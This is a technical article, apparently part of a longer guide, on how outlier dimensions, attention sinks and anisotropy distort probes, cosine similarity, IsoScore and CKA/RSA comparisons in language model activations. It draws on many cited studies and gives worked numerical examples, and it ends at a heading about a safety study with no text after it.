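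Training the probe on individual tokens makes a larger difference than averaging their scores afterwards. If every text contributes the same sink vector $s$ and the two classes have equally many texts, the probe sees that vector equally often with each label. The logistic loss on those examples is lowest when the sink's score, $w^\top s+b$, is zero, so training pushes the score towards zero and the sink adds almost nothing to the average. If one class has three times as many texts, the best score is about 1.1 in magnitude, which is still small. This protection is weaker for a sink at a period, because periods may be more common in one class. A probe trained on averaged vectors doesn't have this protection.

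An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes a version with several heads, each of which computes

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t+\beta t}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top h_k+\beta k}}, \qquad \text{output}=\sum_t \alpha_t\, v^\top h_t$$

where $q$ is a learned query, $\beta$ is a learned preference for earlier or later positions, and $v$ turns each vector into a score. The query starts at zero, so without a position preference the head starts out as a plain average.

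A massive activation can quickly upset this balance. Adam's first step changes each entry of $q$ by roughly the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and Llama 2 7B's values, the two large dimensions alone change the sink's exponent by $0.001\times(2{,}557+1{,}507)$, or about 4.1. If the change is positive, the sink's weight in a 50-token text rises from 2% to 54%, and a second step in the same direction would raise it to about 99%. The output would then be almost the same for every text, and the other tokens would have little influence on further training. If the first change is negative, the sink's weight falls to almost zero. Later steps can reverse either outcome, but training may be unstable.

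Applying RMSNorm without the gain to each token vector first reduces the two values to 55 and −32. The first step then changes the exponent by only about 0.09. The probe can still learn to attend to the sink, but this isn't always a fault. Its attention weights must add up to one, so it could use the sink as a default when no token is relevant, much as the model's own attention heads seem to do. Excluding the sink removes the risk that the probe attends to it when it shouldn't, but also removes this default.

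EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models. On one collection of text classification datasets, probes with eight heads mostly did better than probes on averaged vectors, while single-head probes had mixed results. On another collection, last-token probes generally beat averaging, and attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. Neither comparison measures the effect of sinks. The probes on averaged vectors did better with LBFGS, an optimizer that adapts to differences in scale between dimensions, than with a version of Adam. Either a sink in the average or ordinary outlier dimensions could cause this gap.

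## Anisotropy and what cosine similarity measures

A shared sink token can make the average vectors of unrelated texts similar, but in many models the vectors of two ordinary tokens are similar too. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be near 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy, and often picture the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

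Ethayarajh also measured how similar a word's vectors were across different sentences and subtracted the average similarity between random words. The difference shrank towards the upper layers and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, so two occurrences of "dog" seemed hardly more alike than "dog" and an unrelated word. Ethayarajh concluded that representations in upper layers are more context-specific. Other researchers found that similarities in the last layers of such models barely matched human judgments of word meaning, so late layers seemed to have lost much of what individual words mean.

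### The contribution of each dimension

Timkey and van Schijndel traced these results to a few dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so its average over a set $S$ of random token pairs is also a sum:

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,v)\in S}\cos(u,v) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} C_j, \qquad C_j = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,v)\in S}\frac{u_j v_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If all 768 dimensions of these models contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. The researchers measured the actual shares on 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens. They then removed the largest contributors and calculated the squared correlation between the pairs' similarities before and after, which measures how much of the variation in similarity the remaining dimensions can explain.

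| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share of top dimension | Share of top three | Variation explained without top dimension | Without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 96.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 (last) | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
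| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| XLNet, layer 12 (last) | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, have no dominant dimension. But in XLNet's last layer, removing one dimension almost completely changes which pairs of tokens count as similar. The paper's figures for removing three and five dimensions are identical at every layer of the four transformers, so one set may be a copy of the other, though this doesn't affect the figures for removing one dimension.

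A dimension can raise the average cosine similarity through a large mean and control the variation in similarity through a large variance. In GPT-2's last layer, one dimension supplies 76% of the average, but the other dimensions alone still explain 82% of the variation. In BERT's layer 11, the top dimension supplies a similar share of the average, but the others explain only 4.6% of the variation.

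### Large means and large variances

For a large dataset, the average cosine similarity is the squared length of the average direction:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,k}\cos(x_i,x_k) = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

A dimension with a large mean makes the right-hand side large because it gives every vector a common direction. A dimension that is large and positive at half the tokens and large and negative at the others adds nothing to the right-hand side, but it still determines the similarity of every pair.

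An invented example with 768 dimensions shows how the two effects combine. The values in dimensions 2 to 768 are 1 or −1 at random, and the table varies only dimension 1.

| Values of dimension 1 | Average similarity, raw | Average similarity, centered | Variation explained by the other 767, raw | Variation explained by the other 767, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 100 | 0.93 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
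| half 90, half 110 | 0.93 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| half −100, half 100 | 0 | 0 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Centering reduces the average similarity to zero in the first two rows. This is enough in the first row, where the constant 100 only added the same amount to every similarity. In the second, dimension 1 still takes the values −10 and 10 after centering, and these outweigh the other 767 dimensions combined. Standardizing divides them by 10, after which the other dimensions explain 99.9% of the variation. In the third row, the average is zero even before centering, so it does not show that one dimension dominates.

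XLNet resembles the second row. Its dominant dimension in the last layer has a mean of 180. If it held that value at every token, the average similarity would be about 0.99, given the size of the other dimensions. The measured average is 0.884, so the dimension must be much smaller at some tokens.

Some of this variation comes from sink tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the highest-variance dimension of each layer and found that its value often depended on whether the token was a period or came first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of different inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. For the other tokens, the average was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, so both models remain anisotropic even when first tokens are left out.

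### Similarity and influence on the model's output

If a few dimensions also determined the model's predictions, a similarity measure that reflects only those dimensions might be acceptable. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s)\,\Vert\,P_{x_j=0}(s)\big)$$

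Here $P(s)$ is the model's distribution over possible words for input $s$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The average is over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between dimensions' influence on cosine similarity and their influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

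The dominant dimensions can still be important. The paper notes that removing one often changes the predictions more than removing an ordinary dimension does. Its experiment also removes only one dimension from one layer, whereas Kovaleva et al. and Macocco et al. removed several outliers at once and seriously damaged some models. Still, the experiment shows that the size of a dimension's values is a poor guide to its influence. Cosine similarity weights a dimension by the size of its values, while its effect on the output also depends on the weights that later layers apply to it. Whether such a dimension also holds information about a particular label depends on the model and on fine-tuning.

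### Five ways to compare vectors

Timkey and van Schijndel compared untreated vectors with four simple corrections that do not require retraining the model. They used four datasets with a total of 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, computed the similarity between the two averaged vectors in each pair, and correlated the results with the ratings.

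| Treatment | Result | Where it did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weak match with human ratings in late layers | Last layers |
| Centering | Substantial gains in most models | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardization | The most successful overall | Early layers of BERT |
| Removing the top 7 principal directions after centering | Generally effective | Last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
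| Ranks | Gains in every layer of every model | Often weaker than standardization or removing directions |

Centering failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because their dominant dimensions have exceptionally high variance, as in the second row of the invented example.

Mu and Viswanath developed all-but-the-top, the method that removes principal directions, for models with fixed word vectors. They suggest removing about one direction for every 100 dimensions. The results depended heavily on how many directions were removed. In RoBERTa, removing only the first direction worked better than removing seven, and in GPT-2's last layer no number produced a significant improvement.

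Ranking replaces each entry of a vector with its position when the entries are sorted by size. The similarity of two vectors is then Spearman's correlation, the correlation between their ranks. If the largest entry of a 768-dimensional vector is 2,000, it becomes 768, one more than the next largest, so it can no longer outweigh all the others. Ranking needs no mean or standard deviation from a dataset, which is useful when there are only a few vectors. But a dimension that is the largest in every vector still gets the top rank every time.

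Rank-based similarity also helps with larger models, but only when the variance is concentrated. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders with up to 7 billion parameters. In the nine encoders where a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the rank-based measure improved the correlation with human labels by an average of 0.053 over cosine similarity. In the other ten, the best alternative gained only 0.001. Across encoders, the gain had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest dimension. When Parupudi removed the leading directions, cosine similarity recovered most of what it had lost, and ranks lost nearly all of their advantage. This is good evidence that concentrated variance causes the problem, although removing the directions also removes any other information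 they hold.

### Word meaning in late layers

After standardization, cosine similarities from the late layers matched human ratings as well as those from the middle layers, and sometimes better. The last layers of these models therefore still encoded word meaning, but a few dimensions had prevented cosine similarity from reflecting it. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five dimensions that contributed most in each layer. The average similarity of random words did not exceed 0.25 in any layer, and occurrences of the same word were consistently more similar than random words, including in the last layer of GPT-2.

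This overturns the conclusion that late layers had lost word meaning, but they may still add information about context. The comparison with human ratings averages each word's representation over hundreds of sentences, which removes most of the information specific to any one sentence.

Using a linear probe could have prevented the original mistake, because a probe can give a dominant dimension a small weight, while cosine similarity has no adjustable weights.

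### Competing explanations

Several early accounts attributed anisotropy to rare words. In training, a language model raises the probability of the correct token and lowers that of all the others. A rare token is almost never correct, so training pushes its vector in nearly the same direction at almost every step. Over time, this could shift all the vectors in a common direction.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this account on models where it should not apply. Language models that read and predict characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabularies, yet they were at least as anisotropic as ordinary language models. In three speech models, the average similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers were also anisotropic, but MiT was not, and ViT had low values throughout. Most convolutional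 image networks, which do not use attention, were close to isotropic.

They also passed random inputs through an untrained transformer block, and the outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were. When they added the same vector to every input, the attention weights became more concentrated on a few tokens. As a BERT model trained, its average query and average key moved along a common line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated. They propose that training favours concentrated attention and that anisotropy develops as a result.

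Writing a query as $\bar q+\delta_q$ and the key of token $i$ as $\bar k+\delta_i$, where the bars mark averages, shows which part of this drift could concentrate attention:

$$q^\top k_i = q^\top\bar k + \bar q^\top\delta_i + \delta_q^\top\delta_i$$

For a given query, $q^\top\bar k$ is the same for every token, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Alignment between the average query and the average key therefore can't concentrate attention by itself. A large average query can concentrate attention because it magnifies the differences between keys in the second term. That term favours the same tokens for every query, much like an attention sink. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlational.

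Self-attention cannot be the only cause either. ELMo has no self-attention, and Ethayarajh found anisotropy in both of its contextual layers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, whose final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the token outputs for each sentence instead gave an average similarity of 0.453.

Some transformers seem to be at least partly free of anisotropy. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embeddings, and that training produces this by adjusting their final layer normalization. But *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.8 between the hidden states of different prompts in a Pythia model, excluding the last layer. Li and Subramani also found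 that a single direction held 90% of the variance at a middle layer of Pythia 6.9B. These results may differ from Machina and Mercer's partly because they come from different layers. Machina and Mercer's result is evidence that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers, but anyone probing a middle layer of Pythia should still expect it.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) returned to word frequency, tracking input embeddings during training in the Pythia and SmolLM2 families. The more frequent a token was, the less its vector moved around its average position, with a correlation of about −0.5. In two EuroBERT models, whose developers balanced the training data across languages, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. The paper proposes that this tight clustering hides the curvature of the space and that training then strengthens a small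 number of directions. In its experiments, the directions that best described the activations also received an unusually large share of the gradient. This fits the theory, but like the results on attention, it does not show which came first.

### Clusters and local isotropy

Another explanation is that vectors form separate clusters and look anisotropic only when viewed together. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the vectors inside each cluster are isotropic. To test this, researchers subtract each cluster's mean from its members and recompute the average cosine similarity.

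Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026), in *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, repeated the test on vectors for 2,168 invoices. Before centering, the average similarity was 0.28 for a small sentence model and 0.93 for averaged DeBERTa vectors. After centering by cluster, the average similarity within clusters was −0.015 and 0.002, respectively. They conclude that the space consists of locally isotropic clusters.

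But the test would give nearly the same result for almost any data. If $n$ centered vectors have equal lengths, they add up to zero, and so do all their cosine similarities when each vector's similarity of 1 with itself is included. The average over different vectors must then be

$$-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

regardless of how the variance is distributed. The sentence model's vectors fell into about 60 clusters of 36 or 37 invoices on average, for which the formula gives −0.03. The measured values were −0.015 for one version of the invoice text and −0.031 for another. Centering by accounting category instead of by cluster brought the average down to 0.003. Ceccherini and colleagues take this as a sign that both groupings contribute to the anisotropy, but centering randomly chosen groups would have done the same.

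*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) used a different measure. Centering by cluster made BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic but left GPT-2 far from isotropic, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that using cosine similarity could explain the disagreement. Dimensions that still have high variance after centering, like those in GPT-2's last layer, would produce this pattern.

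Even if clusters don't fully explain anisotropy, removing it doesn't necessarily help. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh showed that equal variance in all directions conflicts with tight clusters, and *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) questions whether making transformer vectors more isotropic is useful.

### How evenly a model uses its dimensions

Average cosine similarity measures only how strongly vectors share a direction, though many researchers use it to judge whether a model uses all its dimensions. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman et al., 2021) defines isotropy as equal variance in every direction, which does not depend on the mean. Rudman and colleagues found that the entries of GPT-2's mean vector range from −32 to 198, so we would expect a high average similarity there however the variance is distributed.

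Their measure, IsoScore, starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the covariance matrix. It scales the list of eigenvalues to a standard length, measures its distance from a list of ones and rescales that distance to lie between 0 and 1. The algebra simplifies to

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{P-1}{d-1}, \qquad P = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

$P$ is known as the participation ratio. If all the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions, $P$ equals $k$. IsoScore is therefore 0 when all the variance lies along one direction and 1 when it is spread equally over every direction. Shifting the data, rotating it or scaling it uniformly does not change the score.

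In the invented example with 768 dimensions, when dimension 1 is always 100, the IsoScore is 0.999 and the average cosine similarity is 0.93. When dimension 1 is 90 or 110, the IsoScore is 0.09 and the average similarity is still 0.93. When it is −100 or 100, the IsoScore is 0.0002 and the average similarity is 0. The case with the most uneven variance therefore looks the most isotropic by average cosine similarity.

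On Wikipedia text, *IsoScore* reports scores below 0.18 at every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. In GPT and GPT-2, the variance was concentrated in about one direction. The scores did not fall significantly in later layers, although average cosine similarity had suggested that those layers were less isotropic. The paper also reports lower average similarities than earlier studies and attributes the difference to those studies' small samples, some of only 1,000 pairs. Sampling noise alone seems unlikely to explain a large gap, because the standard error with 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03.

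For a probe with an L2 penalty, an uneven spread of variance matters more than a shared direction, since the offset absorbs the mean. IsoScore is therefore more informative, but it needs many more examples than dimensions. With equal numbers of each, even perfectly isotropic, normally distributed data would score only about 0.5. IsoScore is also extremely sensitive to sink tokens. In the earlier Llama 2 7B calculation, where one vector in a hundred came from a first token, the largest eigenvalue was around 87,000 and a typical dimension had a variance of 0.1, which would give an IsoScore of about 0.000002. Without the first tokens, the score would be close to 1 if the ordinary dimensions were uncorrelated. First tokens may also partly explain GPT-2's very low scores.

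Some studies report a second measure alongside average cosine similarity. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), for example, also reports the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length. If all the vectors are equally long, this ratio is the square root of the average cosine similarity, so it can't reveal uneven variance either.

### Measurements on recent models

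In current models, the average similarity reveals little about variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models from five families. For each model, they also counted the principal directions needed to cover 98% of the variance at the layer where its languages overlapped most. The table shows six of these models.

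| Model | Average similarity | Directions for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine similarity, but OPT's variance is spread over thousands of directions, while Qwen3's is concentrated in only two. Centering would largely correct cosine similarity in OPT, but those two directions would still dominate it in Qwen3.

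Probes on Qwen3-8B showed that most of the information about a text's language lay outside the two dominant directions, in the remaining directions that together account for under 2% of the variance. Keeping only the leading principal directions before training a language probe would therefore have discarded most of the signal.

Sink tokens may explain part of the pattern in Qwen3, because the first token's massive activations would affect any average that includes it. Holmström and colleagues found that the average similarity was above 0.85 halfway through all 21 models and dropped sharply in the final two layers of most families. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B cancels its massive activations in those same two layers, which is consistent with this explanation. However, OPT shows a similar drop without having a few dominant directions, so sinks are unlikely to be the whole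 explanation.

Results for other models vary widely. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports average similarities from 0.49 in an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 in Gemma 3 1B. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports only about 0.2 for a Mistral model, perhaps because the two studies compared different texts and vectors. An average similarity is hard to interpret unless the study states which tokens, layer and texts it used.

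Variance is often less concentrated in single dimensions than it was in the models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* found that the five dimensions with the highest variance held about 19% of the total on average, ranging from 4% to 31% across models. This is still far more than an even share, which for five dimensions out of 4,096 would be about 0.1%.

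None of these numbers measures how good a model is. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that effective rank, another measure of how evenly a matrix uses its directions, depends strongly on the training batch size and weight decay. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank without reliably improving performance.

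## Comparing layers, models and probe directions

Extreme values also affect the measures researchers use to compare whole layers or models. Researchers run the same examples through both and check whether examples that are close together in one representation are also close in the other. Comparing the vectors entry by entry makes little sense, because two layers can differ in width and dimension 5 of one model has no particular connection to dimension 5 of another.

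### CKA and representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two representations by computing a similarity or distance for every pair of examples in each one, then correlating the two sets of numbers.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) became the more common choice for neural networks after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for that purpose. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of activations, with one row per example and every column centered. Linear CKA is

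$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. The result lies between 0 and 1. It also equals the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, so CKA and RSA are close relatives. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, write them side by side. Their version of RSA leaves out each example's dot product with itself, which CKA includes.

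Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one number doesn't change CKA, or RSA based on dot products or Euclidean distances. Adding a constant vector to every example doesn't change CKA or distance-based RSA either. Stretching a single dimension changes all of these measures. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map, such as the older canonical correlation analysis (CCA), gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as examples. They also found that image networks trained from different initializations had similar large principal components, and argued that a measure should take this into account.

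### What one shared dimension does to the score

The price is that high-variance directions count for much more than the rest. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write linear CKA as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

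Here $\lambda_i^X$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of $X$, and $u_i^X$ is the vector of the examples' positions along that direction, scaled to length one. If one direction dominates each representation, CKA is close to the squared cosine between the $u$ vectors of the two dominant directions, whatever the other directions contain.

A single shared outlier dimension can give two otherwise unrelated models a high CKA. Suppose each model has 768 dimensions. Dimension 1 is 10 or −10, equally often, and always has the same value in both models. The other 767 dimensions are each 1 or −1, chosen independently at random in each model. Dimension 1 then accounts for only 11.5% of each model's variance, but CKA is $100^2/(100^2+767)$, or 0.93.

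| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.93 |
| RSA, ordinary correlation of distances | 0.93 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0.75 |
| Share of variance that a linear regression predicts | 0.12 |
| Average squared correlation in CCA | 0.001 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.02 |
| Linear CKA after standardizing | 0.001 |

The neighbour score is the average fraction of an example's 10 nearest neighbours that the two models share. It assumes 1,000 examples, so chance would give 0.01. The other scores assume unlimited data. Rank correlation limits the effect of dimension 1 but doesn't remove it, and its score would stay at 0.75 however large dimension 1 became.

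A few very long vectors have the same effect on CKA if the same examples are long in both models, even when the vectors point along different dimensions. In the earlier Llama 2 7B calculation, one vector in a hundred came from a first token. If two models both had the variances from that calculation but nothing else in common, their CKA would differ from 1 by less than a hundred-millionth. With a single first token among 10,000 vectors, it would still be 0.9999.

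RSA results depend on the similarity measure. With Euclidean distances, first tokens are far from all other tokens in both models, which again pushes the correlation towards 1. Cosine similarity removes the difference in length, but first tokens are still nearly identical to each other. If they make up 1% of the vectors, two otherwise unrelated models with 4,096 evenly used dimensions would have an RSA score of about 0.3.

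### Dominant images and moved points

Nguyen and colleagues studied very deep or wide ResNets, in which CKA heatmaps show large blocks of consecutive layers that look almost identical. Most images fell near zero along the first principal direction of these layers, but a small number lay orders of magnitude further out. These outlying images had similar backgrounds, blue in one network and white in an identical network trained from a different random initialization. Their activation vectors were unusually long, and plain blue images produced even longer ones in the first network.

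When the researchers left out the most dominant 10% of images, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they tested. In one network, leaving out 1% was enough. The layers in a block shared a strong response to a background colour, but the heatmap showed little about how they represented the other images.

Language models should show similar blocks if the data include first tokens. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and carries nearly the same massive activations from layer 2 to layer 30. These activations alone would bring CKA between any two layers in that range close to 1.

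Extreme values can also push CKA down. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which they had moved some of the points a distance $c$ in one direction. If $S$ is the set of points left in place and $\rho$ is its share of the data, at most one half, they prove that

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{P}$$

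where $P$ is the participation ratio from the discussion of IsoScore. Moving a single point has the same limit as moving all the others, so the result covers lone outliers too. With 10,000 examples, a participation ratio of 100 and a point of average length, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.001, although 9,999 points are exactly where they were.

They then moved the activations of one image class in the last hidden layer of a small image network, in a direction that kept them on the same side of every class boundary. CKA between the original and moved versions dropped to nearly 0, but one linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both. They also trained the network to change its CKA heatmap while keeping its outputs. CKA between its first and last layers became high, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. In a related test that raised the similarity between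 all layers, the network had pushed part of one class far from the rest.

Davari and colleagues made these manipulations deliberately and acknowledge that some may not arise in many applications. But massive activations are a naturally occurring version. If one model has them and the other doesn't, as with Llama 2 and GPT-OSS, CKA could be low even if the models' ordinary tokens are arranged similarly.

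Davari and colleagues cite a result from Ding and others that may be more worrying for probes. Removing low-variance principal directions hardly changed CKA, even when it substantially reduced probe accuracy. A high CKA between two representations therefore doesn't mean that a probe will work equally well on both. For similar reasons, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses CKA only to describe overall geometry and warns against treating it as a measure of linear separability.

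### Tests on language models

Researchers are still studying whether language models come to represent the world in the same way. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that large models trained on broad data converge, even across architectures. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compares Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5, an older Google model, and finds that the answer depends partly on the similarity measure. The table gives the results for the middle layers, with randomly initialized copies of the same models as a baseline. Procrustes analysis measures how well a rotation can fit one representation to the other.

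| Models | CKA | Procrustes | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Untrained | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training made the two models much less similar as measured by CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models, and prefers the neighbour measure. The first token can't be responsible, because the study had already excluded it from Qwen2's averages. When it was included, almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1.

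Large dimensions plausibly explain the trained models' low scores, but the untrained models' high scores probably have another cause. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA tends towards 1, even for unrelated random matrices, when dimensions far outnumber examples. The examples are then all nearly perpendicular in both representations, so the two tables of dot products look alike. For $n$ examples and $d$ equally varied dimensions, the expected value is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With this study's concept lists of 24 pairs, or 48 items, and models of around 800 dimensions, that would be about 0.94. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this.

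The neighbour measure isn't clearly the better guide either. Cárdenas Piepereit also trained small networks to translate one model's activations into another's and tested whether the result was closest to the correct question out of 20. This worked 45% to 50% of the time between generative models but 5% of the time, which is chance, from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. The low CKA for that pair matched the outcome better than the neighbour score did, but the test set was small.

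Clipping also limits extreme values. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) clips activations at the 95th percentile of their absolute values, scales each vector to length one and then computes debiased CKA. In the invented example, a single cut-off for the whole table would be 1, so the shared dimension would shrink to the size of the others and CKA would fall from 0.93 to 0.001. But clipping can destroy information, since a column that alternates between 90 and 110 would become constant. Standardizing would preserve the difference.

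### Identical functions with different scores

Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have low similarity under CKA or RSA. Yamins and Nayebi compare a network with two features to one that contains many copies of the first feature and divides the original outgoing weight among them, so its output is the same. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA between the two networks is 0.77 with ten copies and approaches 0.71 as the number of copies grows. Multiplying the first feature by $\sqrt{10}$ and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor also gives a CKA of 0.77.

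Their remedy is to count each distinct feature once, at unit length. Standardizing would undo the rescaling but not the copying. They prove that, under certain conditions, their method gives a perfect score to two networks whose adjacent layers match up to a linear map. The proof covers networks with simple element-wise functions such as ReLU. It doesn't carry over directly to a transformer's residual stream, where enlarging one column also changes what RMSNorm divides all the others by. Still, the example shows that a low CKA alone isn't evidence that two networks work differently.

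### The cosine between two directions

Researchers also compare individual directions, for instance to see whether a model represents deception and sycophancy in related ways. They usually compute the cosine similarity between two mean differences or two probes, and high-variance dimensions can inflate it.

Suppose a researcher sorts texts into two classes at random, computes the difference between the class means, and then repeats this with fresh texts. Both differences are pure noise, but they tend to be largest in the same dimensions, the ones where the activations vary most. The cosine between them has a typical magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the effective number of dimensions over which the variance is spread. This is 0.016 for 4,096 equally varied dimensions and 0.32 for ten, the effective number at the control token in Llama 3.1. A cosine of 0.3 between two concepts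 could therefore be within the range expected by chance in one model and far above it in another.

The covariance-corrected, or whitened, cosine reduces this problem by comparing the directions after the whitening transform:

$$\cos_w(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}{\sqrt{(a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a)(b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b)}}$$

For example, suppose the dimensions are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, and the two mean differences are $a=(3,1,0)$ and $b=(3,0,1)$. Their plain cosine is 0.90, but their whitened cosine is only 0.08 because the shared difference of 3 is only 0.3 standard deviations.

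The whitened cosine $\cos_w(a,b)$ between two mean differences equals the correlation between the scores of their discriminant probes, which have weights $\Sigma^{-1}a$ and $\Sigma^{-1}b$, on the data used to estimate $\Sigma$. For two trained probes with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, the formula for this correlation uses $\Sigma$ instead of $\Sigma^{-1}$, with $w_a^\top\Sigma w_b$ in the numerator. Applying $\Sigma^{-1}$ to probe weights would be the wrong correction because it would further downweight high-variance directions, where the weights already tend to be small.

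### A safety study that uses the corrected cosine

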